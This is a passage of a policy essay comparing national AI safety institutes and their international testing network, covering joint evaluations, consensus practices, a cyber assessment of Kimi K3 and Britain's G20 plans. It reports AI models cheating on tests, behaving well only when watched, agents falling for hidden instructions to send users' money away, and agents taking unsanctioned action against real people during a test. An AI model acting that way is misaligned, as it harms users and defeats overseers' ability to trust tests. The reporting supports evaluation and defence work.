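The centre's host institution is a better explanation than the national vision of AI for the work that continued. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from the company's partnership with the centre. Officials under Biden could have approved the same project. But a benchmark is a set of test questions, so it does not replace the reports on particular models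 that the centre has stopped publishing.

The centre's host may soon change in practice, if the White House carries out the plan that Reuters described and takes over the centre's senior officials. If the centre's testing then changed direction under the same president, that would be evidence that hosts matter more than the American record has suggested so far.

Britain is almost the reverse. Its institute has kept most of its research agenda under three prime ministers, through one change of name and one change of department. The change of party explains the timing of the new name and perhaps the exclusion of bias from the institute's work. Neither the change of party nor the host department explains why research on loss of control continued after ministers stopped mentioning it.

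Two explanations remain for the British institute's steadiness. Conservatives and Labour shared a vision in which government experts master a dangerous technology. The institute also had more than 100 specialists, many of whom had presumably joined to work on the original agenda, and enough money to keep them. Staff seem the more direct cause, since people with expertise in controlling AI will tend to keep studying it. British ministers also inherit permanent officials, while a new American president replaces the top layer of most agencies. That difference would make a British institute steadier even if the two countries had identical visions of AI.

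South Korea's institute also outlasted a change of party in government. One possible explanation is the shared ambition to lead in AI. A simpler one is that the National Assembly had given the institute a basis in law, with votes from both sides.

A shared enthusiasm for adoption can't explain why Japan and Singapore built quite different AI safety institutes. Both countries want more people to use AI, and both depend on foreign models. But Japan's institute coordinates ministries and writes guides for domestic companies, while Singapore's tests models in its neighbours' languages and looks abroad for partners.

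The institutes' hosts and the size of the home market can account for many of the differences. Japan has a large home market and several ministries with a claim to AI policy, so a committee that serves domestic industry was a natural result. Companies in Singapore have to sell abroad almost from the start, so they need tests that foreigners will trust. Japan's older vision also favours a domestic focus, and Singapore's an international one. These visions might also have contributed, but host and market size are enough to explain the difference between the two countries, so the comparison gives no reason to think that the visions were necessary.

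Canada and Britain drew on some of the same experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who advised the taskforce that became Britain's institute. But Britain hired its own testers, while Canada mainly paid outside researchers.

Britain and Canada could each have afforded some version of the other's design. Britain's budget was much larger, but the American centre employed its own testers with roughly as much money as Canada had. The existence of suitable hosts doesn't fully explain the difference either, because Britain also had some and chose not to use them.

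National imaginaries explain the difference between Canada and Britain better than they explain the other differences. Canadian governments had credited publicly funded scientists with the country's success in AI since 2017, so funding more of them was the obvious way to deal with a new problem. British ministers thought the state lacked understanding and wanted experts inside it. Canadian officials probably did simply reuse an organisation that had worked before, but that organisation was central to AI policy because an earlier government had built its strategy around the pioneers.

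### Criticisms of the concept

It is circular to infer a national vision from an institute's founding paper and then use that vision to explain the paper. Bacchi (2022) raises a closely related worry in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR*. WPR is the method she developed for examining how policies represent the problems they are meant to solve. She thinks scholars tend to treat imaginaries as "things" that make events happen, and she wants them to spell out what an imaginary consists of and where it came from.

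Jasanoff and Kim had partly answered this in 2013, in a passage that Bacchi quotes. They wrote that imaginaries are "never strictly determinative of policy outcomes" but cultural resources that help shape how societies respond to innovation. The Harvard STS Program also suggests combining official texts with interviews, direct observation, images and studies of public controversies. If the same vision appears in a ministry's budget, a protest and a popular film, the evidence for it does not rest on a single document.

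Svea Kiesewetter, Lina Rahm and Johanna Tangnäs, who replied to Bacchi on the same page, suggest a more cautious approach, in which scholars could read "collectively imagined" as "often represented as" and so avoid treating the imaginary as an agent. This removes the circularity, but also most of the explanation. It is useful to know that officials often represent AI as a route to growth, but we still don't know whether representing it this way made them choose one kind of institute over another.

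Checking dates isn't enough, because a vision that predates a mandate may not have influenced the people who wrote it. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how ideas about AI risk reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and recommend interviews to find out. Early drafts of the institutes' mandates would be at least as useful, since they could show which risks officials added or removed, and when.

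Bacchi also objects that the concept makes nations look more united than they are. She traces the related idea of an American "political culture" to the 1920s, when, she argues, it helped to play down worries about strikes and riots. Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, also considers the differences inside an imaginary, and asks whether scholars who compare very different imaginaries are still comparing the same kind of thing. The institutes provide plenty of examples for both critics. Harris and Vance, for instance, each spoke for the United States about AI within 16 months of each other, and agreed on little beyond American leadership.

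Jasanoff, quoted by Hendriks and colleagues, writes that several imaginaries can coexist in a society "in tension or in a productive dialectical relationship". Institutions can then make one of them dominant. Hendriks and colleagues cite work by Levidow and Raman on how official processes favoured market-based visions of technology and pushed public accountability aside. They also describe the opposite result in Sweden, where experts and some policymakers embraced technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air but the wider public never did.

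That answer is convincing, and it suggests that part of the institutes' mandates may have come from somewhere other than the nation. *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, says that expert bodies can have their own imaginaries. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner uses the term "vanguard vision" for a small elite's vision that has not yet spread more widely.

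Fear of losing control of AI seems to be an imaginary shared by researchers in different countries. This is an inference from a pattern in the table. Loss of control appears in the first British and South Korean mandates, and concern about it also appears in the EU's Code of Practice, some Canadian grants and the founding text of the Chinese association. These places have little in common in their national visions of AI, but they have overlapping circles of researchers who read each other's work, sit on the same panels and advise governments. An imaginary held by those researchers would explain the shared concern better than ten national imaginaries could, although some of the researchers would say that the evidence alone persuaded them.

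Imaginaries are also difficult to apply to safety institutes because the institutes exist to deal with futures that nobody wants. Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff* explains that Jasanoff gives priority to desirable futures and treats fears as secondary to the hope of something better. Her colleagues at the Harvard STS Program do consider fears, and treat *Frankenstein* and *Godzilla* as evidence of how societies imagine technology out of control.

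Still, a government's hopes for AI do not determine its fears. A government that wants to lead in AI might worry about bioweapons, Chinese competition or public distrust, and each worry would produce a different mandate. This may be why earlier national visions of AI explain the form of several institutes better than their choice of risks.

Official statements may also reflect strategy rather than belief. A separate school, the sociology of expectations, studies claims about the future as tools for attracting attention and money. Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference with Industry 4.0, a German programme for connecting factories to digital networks. Trade associations used the slogan to persuade their members to invest, but it also expressed a wider hope for Germany's industrial future. Jasanoff's school accepts that the same vision can be both a tool and a hope. The Harvard STS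 Program writes that imaginaries serve "both as the ends of policy and as instruments of legitimation".

On this view, a minister's sincerity hardly matters, because even a cynical minister would choose arguments that the public already finds persuasive, and those choices would reveal something about the public. That is a fair point about speeches, but for mandates, decisions about what a government will risk or spend are better evidence. The EU risked a dispute with powerful American companies when it demanded their documents, which suggests that it meant what it had written about trustworthy AI. India's tiny allocation for safe and trusted AI is a better guide to its priorities than the subject's place among the AI mission's pillars.

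Maxigas and ten Oever go further in *Overcoming Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, arguing that the concept has reached the limits of what it can explain. They think it accounts too little for unequal power over infrastructure and the institutions that govern it, and want research to start from power and physical technology instead of visions. For example, a few companies own the most capable models, so even the well-funded British institute had to negotiate to keep its access. Visions influence what access governments request, but outside the EU these companies largely decide whether to grant it.

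The last objection is that a vision that changes at an election is only a party programme. A possible reply draws on the Harvard STS Program's distinction between imaginaries and policy agendas. The American imaginary would be what both presidents took for granted: the country should lead, private companies should build the technology, and the government should mostly measure it and ask for cooperation.

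Oldenburg and Papyshev apply the concept differently. They read Biden's order as an attempt to contain danger by setting thresholds for computing power, and see a shift towards "accelerationist and techno-nationalist rhetoric" under Trump. The assumptions both presidents shared can explain why the centre has always been small and voluntary, but not why its purpose changed. Two rival imaginaries can explain the change, but so can the election result, which is much easier to observe.

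### Where the concept adds something

The following judgements are inferences from public documents, and interviews with the officials who wrote the mandates could overturn them.

The earlier vision adds most to the explanation in Singapore's case. One would not have expected tests for racial stereotypes in nine countries from a privacy research centre or a summit, although commercial interest might also explain them.

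Canada's vision of AI helps explain who received funding and a few of the social projects, but not the work on disinformation or most of the alignment research. India's vision explains the emphasis on languages and local harms, though mainly through the AI mission that came before the institute.

The concept of imaginaries helps explain why the EU decided to legislate, but not why the Code of Practice covers the four risks it does. In France, the concept fits the defence secretariat's leading role, though giving the secretariat the lead was also a practical choice.

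The British vision of AI explains why the government set up a body of experts without legal powers better than it explains that body's list of risks or its new name. In China, the old pairing of development with security explains the association's name, but a small group of experts had more to do with its creation.

Japan's imaginary is mostly the industry ministry's long-standing policy described in grander terms. The main exception is the definition of "human-centric". The imaginary also explains little in South Korea, where the Seoul summit and ETRI's work for industry account for most of the institute's mandate.

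Imaginaries add least to our understanding of the changes in the United States. Someone who knew only the result of the 2024 election could have predicted that the word "safety" might be dropped. Vance's vision of American AI is still the best explanation only for the order to resist other countries' regulation.

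## What the differences mean for international coordination

Eight of the ten bodies in that comparison belong to one international network, together with Australia and Kenya. They have kept cooperating since 2024, although their governments wanted different things from them. But the members have narrowed their joint work from reducing the risks of advanced AI to measuring what it can do. The narrower focus makes cooperation easier, but it doesn't settle what anyone should do when a measurement is alarming.

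### From Seoul to San Diego

The network began as one paragraph in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which the leaders of ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They wanted their testing methods to be compatible. They also listed things they might share, including information about models' capabilities and risks, records of AI harms and incidents, and tests they could write together, but no government promised to share anything in particular.

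The next day at the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from a wider group, including India, issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China did not sign either text. According to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), participants also agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose "severe risks". CFG expected governments to confirm the thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025.

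The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not join as separate members, while Kenya joined without having signed it. The network's mission statement (2024) describes its members as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to minimise harm. It sets four priorities (research, testing, guidance and inclusion) and qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

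The members did not name any specific danger in that statement, so an institute that studied pathogens and one that studied stereotypes could both sign it. This was sensible for a new group, but it meant the members had never agreed on which risks the group was meant to reduce.

The Paris summit showed how far apart their governments were. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which dealt with access to the technology, its energy use and its effects on work. It contained none of the thresholds that CFG had expected. Britain and the United States refused to sign. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. The United States objected to the summit's whole direction, as Vance's speech had made plain. The two governments with the most experience of testing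 frontier models therefore rejected the declaration for nearly opposite reasons.

The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) noted. The aims in the UK government's press release announcing the name, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, also differ from those in the mission statement.

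| | Mission statement, November 2024 | Renaming release, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Risks and capabilities of advanced AI | The science of measuring and evaluating AI |
| Testing | Common best practices and joint exercises | "Rigorous, practical ways of testing" |
| Guidance | Shared approaches to interpreting tests | Best practices in evaluation, with no mention of interpretation |
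| Inclusion | Countries "at all levels of development" | Benefits "for everyone", with no specific plan |
| Main reason | Minimise harm and spread the benefits | Public trust, adoption, jobs and innovation |

Of the priorities in the mission statement, testing carried over most fully into the press release. The mission statement had named no specific hazards, but the press release does not even use the word "risk". The two are different kinds of document, and one British press office may have chosen the emphasis, but the network's later publications kept the new focus.

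By then Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their own institutes' names, and the American centre hosted the San Diego meeting. The network's new name may have made it easier for the Americans to stay, since their administration had rejected the word "safety", though no member has publicly given that reason for the change.

The two governments still describe the same network meetings and technical documents in their own national terms. Narayan, the British minister, said the network's mission was "to make trust the foundation of progress". In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), American officials said their centre took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". They also promised to keep advocating for American interests.

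### Three joint tests

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began testing models together before the network formally existed. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released openly. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results on two public tests, one of school mathematics problems and one of reading comprehension. The reading score combines the accuracy and completeness of the answers.

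| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Mathematics, after checking | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers to find out why the mathematics scores differed. They traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to the limit on how long the model's working could be. If a limit cuts off a correct solution before the last line, the model gets no credit for it. Once the teams had dealt with this, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

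The reading scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently, not because anyone made a mistake. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. The American score was therefore closer to the best the model could do, and the other scores were closer to what a less careful user would get. A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs the best-case result, while a company choosing a product may need the ordinary one.

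The American institute also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The members had chosen all of these tests to practise working together, and acknowledged that they were too easy to reveal anything dangerous.

The members presented their second exercise in Paris in February 2025. It examined whether results changed with the language of the test, and how well AI models could grade other models' answers compared with human graders (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Government, 2025) lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea.

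The third exercise tested AI agents. Members published it at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the half on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyberattack tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

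For Singapore's half, the members gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, from English and French to Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or a password in one of the posts the agent was asked to publish.

The larger model passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 percent. An agent could fail by doing harm, but also by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use its tools, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent was dangerous. The sample was also small, and each model attempted each task only once per language. Even so, the pass rates were well below those in the second exercise, where the models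 only had to hold conversations.

The two AI graders also did badly. One disagreed with human graders on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. They were usually more lenient than the human graders. When a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the human graders recognised a crime, but the AI graders classified the request as harmless. This matters for institutes with few staff because automated grading is the cheapest way to test a model at scale.

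Seah and colleagues conclude that testers need realistic tools and should examine each step an agent takes as well as the outcome. They also recommend that testers agree in advance on ambiguous tasks. For example, the members had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Privacy laws and medical customs differ between countries, so even a pass or fail can depend on a national judgement.

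The United States does not appear among the participants in the second or third exercise. The change of administration in January 2025 may partly explain this, but the American centre was also small and continued to work with Britain separately.

### What the members agreed on and left open

The UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. Most are good scientific practice. Testers should decide what they want to learn before they start, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, check for errors and report how uncertain the results are. They should also make their main findings clear to non-specialists and consider different languages and cultures. The last point keeps a little of the original aim of inclusion.

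Members left five questions open:

- whether every test needs a "risk model", meaning an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm;
- what testers should do first when money and time are short;
- what information they should share, and what they should keep secret;
- how flexible standard report forms should be;
- how to test a complete AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

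The first question concerns the basic purpose of a safety institute. The British institute tests whether a model can find flaws in software because attackers could use that ability. A body that mainly helps companies choose products can measure general performance without any theory of harm. Members with either purpose could accept the same list because it left the question open.

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, and finished its first detailed guide, *Best Practice* (2026), under its new name, abbreviated as NAAIMES. The guide is for independent organisations that test models for businesses and governments, and it covers automated tests that others have already written. The Australian Government published the same guide in Australia as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

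Much of the advice would have helped in the earlier exercises. Testers should always score answers the same way, but they may adjust their instructions to a model to find its best performance. They should test those adjustments on most of the questions and reserve the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final result. Otherwise they might choose instructions that happen to suit the questions they report on. They should also compare an AI grader's decisions with a sample of human ones and keep full records of each test.

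The guide leaves out several kinds of testing that matter most for frontier risk, including red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do a dangerous task, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which was the only example the network gave in 2024 of the guidance it planned to provide.

There are fair reasons for starting small. A new organisation is likely to run automated tests first, and the members plan to work on agents next. They also refer readers to outside guidance on some of the missing subjects. But members found it easier to agree on how to produce test results than on how to interpret them.

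The guide is based mostly on a NIST document. In February, NIST had already noted with satisfaction that the network's points of agreement reflected many of its centre's efforts. One host agency's practices have therefore spread to other countries, including some whose governments had quite different visions of AI.

Members have begun to answer the open questions separately. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists their contributions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete systems, which is close to what it already does for companies. France's institute advised testers to first identify the decision a result will inform, then start with tests that need few resources and go further only if those find something. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as safety allows, a natural position for a programme run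 largely by academics.

### Why measurement is easy to share

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer, two scholars of science and technology studies, described a similar kind of cooperation in 1989. They studied a natural history museum in California that depended on professional biologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators. Each group had its own reasons for caring about an animal specimen, but they could work together because they followed the same rules for collecting and labelling it. Star and Griesemer used the term *boundary objects* for things that keep the same identity everywhere but mean different things to different groups.

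People can use the same test result for different purposes without agreeing on what AI is for, as long as they trust the measurement. Suppose several institutes agree that a particular agent leaks confidential data in a third of its tasks. A Singaporean company might decide not to buy the agent. An official in Brussels could use the finding as evidence in an investigation, an American official could compare it with the figure for a Chinese rival, and a Canadian academic could publish a paper on it.

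This explains why the network has survived so many changes of government and vocabulary. The explanation is an inference from the network's documents, since its members have not described their cooperation in these terms. It also suggests that cooperation will be hardest when a result requires several governments to act together.

### Following a dangerous result

Britain's institute might test an American model two weeks before its planned release and find that it can break into a company's network and take control without human help.

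The developer would hear about the attack first, because the institute can access the model only with the developer's consent. British ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre would probably hear next. The other members of the network are less certain to hear. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian contribution, suggests that testers should decide separately what to tell the public, trusted governments and the developer. Under this approach, Britain could securely send details of the attack to other members and publish only a general description.

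But this is one member's proposal, and nothing in the network's published texts obliges Britain to follow it. The developer might also object, because a warning to the network would reach the EU's AI Office, which is both a member and a regulator that can punish the company. A company that expected this might be less willing to show Britain its next model. Britain could warn only some members, but then the coordination would not involve the whole network.

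Members that did hear would classify the problem differently and have different ways to respond.

| Member | How its documents treat such an ability | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| UK | A security risk | Warn ministers and the public, appeal to the developer |
| US | A "demonstrable" risk to national security | Run its own voluntary tests, warn other agencies |
| EU | One of four systemic risks | Demand documents and access, help the Commission restrict the model |
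| Japan | Harmful output that companies should test for | Advise ministries, update its guides |
| Singapore | Not named in its institute's description of its work | Advise the government, help companies test products |
| Canada | A cybersecurity risk | Advise ministers, fund research |
| France | A risk to national security | Involve its cybersecurity agency |
| South Korea | Abuse of AI | Advise the ministry that enforces the AI law |

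The comparison relies on each body's published remit, but a government could improvise in an emergency. Almost all of the bodies would recognise the danger, but only the EU could order the developer to act under an AI law that its own body helps to enforce, and that order would apply only in Europe. The AI Act's exemption for testing before release might also delay the order. The fastest remedy would be for the developer to delay the release voluntarily.

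The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American bodies published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had tested whether the model could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

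In another test, Kimi K3 had to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. It gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average. The results were reassuring by comparison, but the testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. By contrast, they had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full abilities.

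Britain and the United States cooperated well here, despite their different mandates. They shared a method, worked quickly and published the result while there was still time for companies to prepare. But they had no network partner in China to approach, and no power over Moonshot. If they had found a much more dangerous model, they would have had no agreed way through the network to ask for a delay, and a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

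Agreement would be harder still if the danger were loss of control. The network's guide advises testers to report signs that a model knows it is being tested, and to look for cheating. It rightly treats both as problems with a test's accuracy, but a model that behaves well only when watched is also what researchers who worry about loss of control fear most. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability. Because the guide treats such behaviour as a measurement problem, members can study it together without agreeing on whether it is dangerous.

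Tests can also cause incidents. In 2026, the British institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test. It published its findings and improved its security. The network's guide leaves the design of secure test environments to other documents. But an agent that escapes from one country's test could easily affect people in another, so a common procedure for reporting escapes would be useful to every member, regardless of its government's vision for AI.

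### The countries outside, and the American centre

India and China are the largest countries whose safety bodies are outside the network. India is already fairly close to it, having signed the wider ministerial statement in Seoul, and the network's members planned to meet at the summit India hosted in February 2026. Joining would give India access to methods it can't easily afford to develop.

Coordinating with China is harder, since the United States says it takes part in the network partly to counter authoritarian influence. Other members have good reasons for caution too, because a detailed test of cyber ability can help an attacker. But China's developers release many of the strongest open models, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to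 ten months for most of 2025. If the network persuaded American companies to restrict a dangerous ability, an open model might have a similar one in less than a year.

Scientists from both countries do contribute to the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain's institute coordinated the interim version of May 2024. The full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments, including those of China and India, nominated experts to an advisory panel. The reports summarise the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but do not recommend policies.

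The leaders in Seoul intended to use this report to guide and align their policies. It can partly do so, because governments that disagree about regulation can still start from the same facts. But its 2026 edition warned that tests before release do not reliably show how a model will perform or what risks it will pose in the real world. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes growing agreement on this problem among experts and across jurisdictions. The network has concentrated on testing, which its members' shared evidence shows to be limited. Better measurement might narrow the gap between test results and real-world behavior, which is a good argument for the network's work, but the gap is also a reason for governments to prepare before a conclusive test exists.

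It is unclear how much the American centre still takes part in the network. The network counted the United States among its members in July 2026, and its guide relied heavily on American work. Since then, Trump has changed the centre's name and the White House has planned to take over some of its senior staff. NIST does not mention the network in its description of the renamed centre, but this is weak evidence of a withdrawal. The network was also missing from the centre's six tasks in 2025, and the centre still hosted the San Diego meeting later that year. Neither the centre nor the network appears to have announced a withdrawal.

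The centre's recent draft on uplift covers a subject missing from the network's guide. The other members could adopt the draft even if the Americans stopped attending meetings. They would find it harder to replace American test results, which the centre no longer publishes, or the centre's contacts with the companies that build most of the leading models.

### Specialists without a common aim

Some differences between members are an advantage. Singapore can find failures in languages that British testers don't speak, Britain can run cyber tests that few others could afford, the American centre knows how to write standards, and the EU can require answers. CFG wrote in 2024 that each country's wish to shape AI governance in its own way had led to "positive competitive dynamics", with new institutes appearing in several places. Some companies told CFG they chose to work with Britain's institute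 because it did the best work.

Independent teams also catch each other's mistakes. In the first joint exercise, Singapore's mathematics score looked normal until the teams compared it with two others. A single world institute might have published the wrong number. If every institute had the same mandate, they could all overlook the same risk or change course after the same election.

CFG also identified the weakness in this arrangement. All the governments in Seoul wanted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but each could interpret the phrase for itself. Specialists are useful to one another only if they share their findings and somebody combines them. The network has a coordinator, but its published texts don't make anyone responsible for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, or require members to warn one another. As each government redefines its own institute's job, a risk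 could also drop out of every institute's mandate without anyone deciding to ignore it.

How much these differences matter depends on the risk. If a chatbot gives biased answers in Malay, Singapore can deal with much of the problem itself, even if the US government has no interest. But a model that helps people attack computer networks can harm countries that never tested it. For that kind of risk, ten well-designed mandates are less useful without an agreement on who warns whom and what happens after a warning. The division of labour is working reasonably well for research, but members have not yet built much of a safety system on it.

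### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham hopes to reach a broader agreement on AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. In September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he set out principles that included human control, transparency, independent verification and sharing the benefits of AI widely, according to The Straits Times. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) calls the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and says it would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

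The G20 includes China and India, which the network does not, but it leaves out Singapore and Kenya. It also normally works by consensus, so one determined government can block or weaken a text. The United States leads the group in 2026, and in September the members agreed on principles for emerging technologies meant to speed up innovation, investment and growth, according to *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (IANS, 2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House official who said Washington would press other members not to create new oversight bodies.

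Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles to Burnham's compact. Its headline describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing". If only willing countries joined, the compact might have much the same members as the network, and would need to add obligations to be worth having.

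The British government wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a case for this order, since a purely British law would have limited reach. But it means the British institute may have to wait for legal powers until governments with very different views of AI reach an agreement.

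Human control and shared benefits are broad enough for nearly every government to accept, as "trustworthy" AI was at Bletchley. Independent verification would be much more demanding, because governments would have to decide who checks, whether developers may refuse, and what result should stop a release. The network can help with the methods, but it has put off deciding how to interpret results, and most of its members can't yet test the strongest models by themselves.

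Incident reporting looks like the most promising place to start. Burnham has said the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Well before then, the institutes could agree on whom to warn, and how quickly, when a test goes wrong or finds something dangerous. This would not require a new oversight body, so it would avoid at least the objection Washington has already made.
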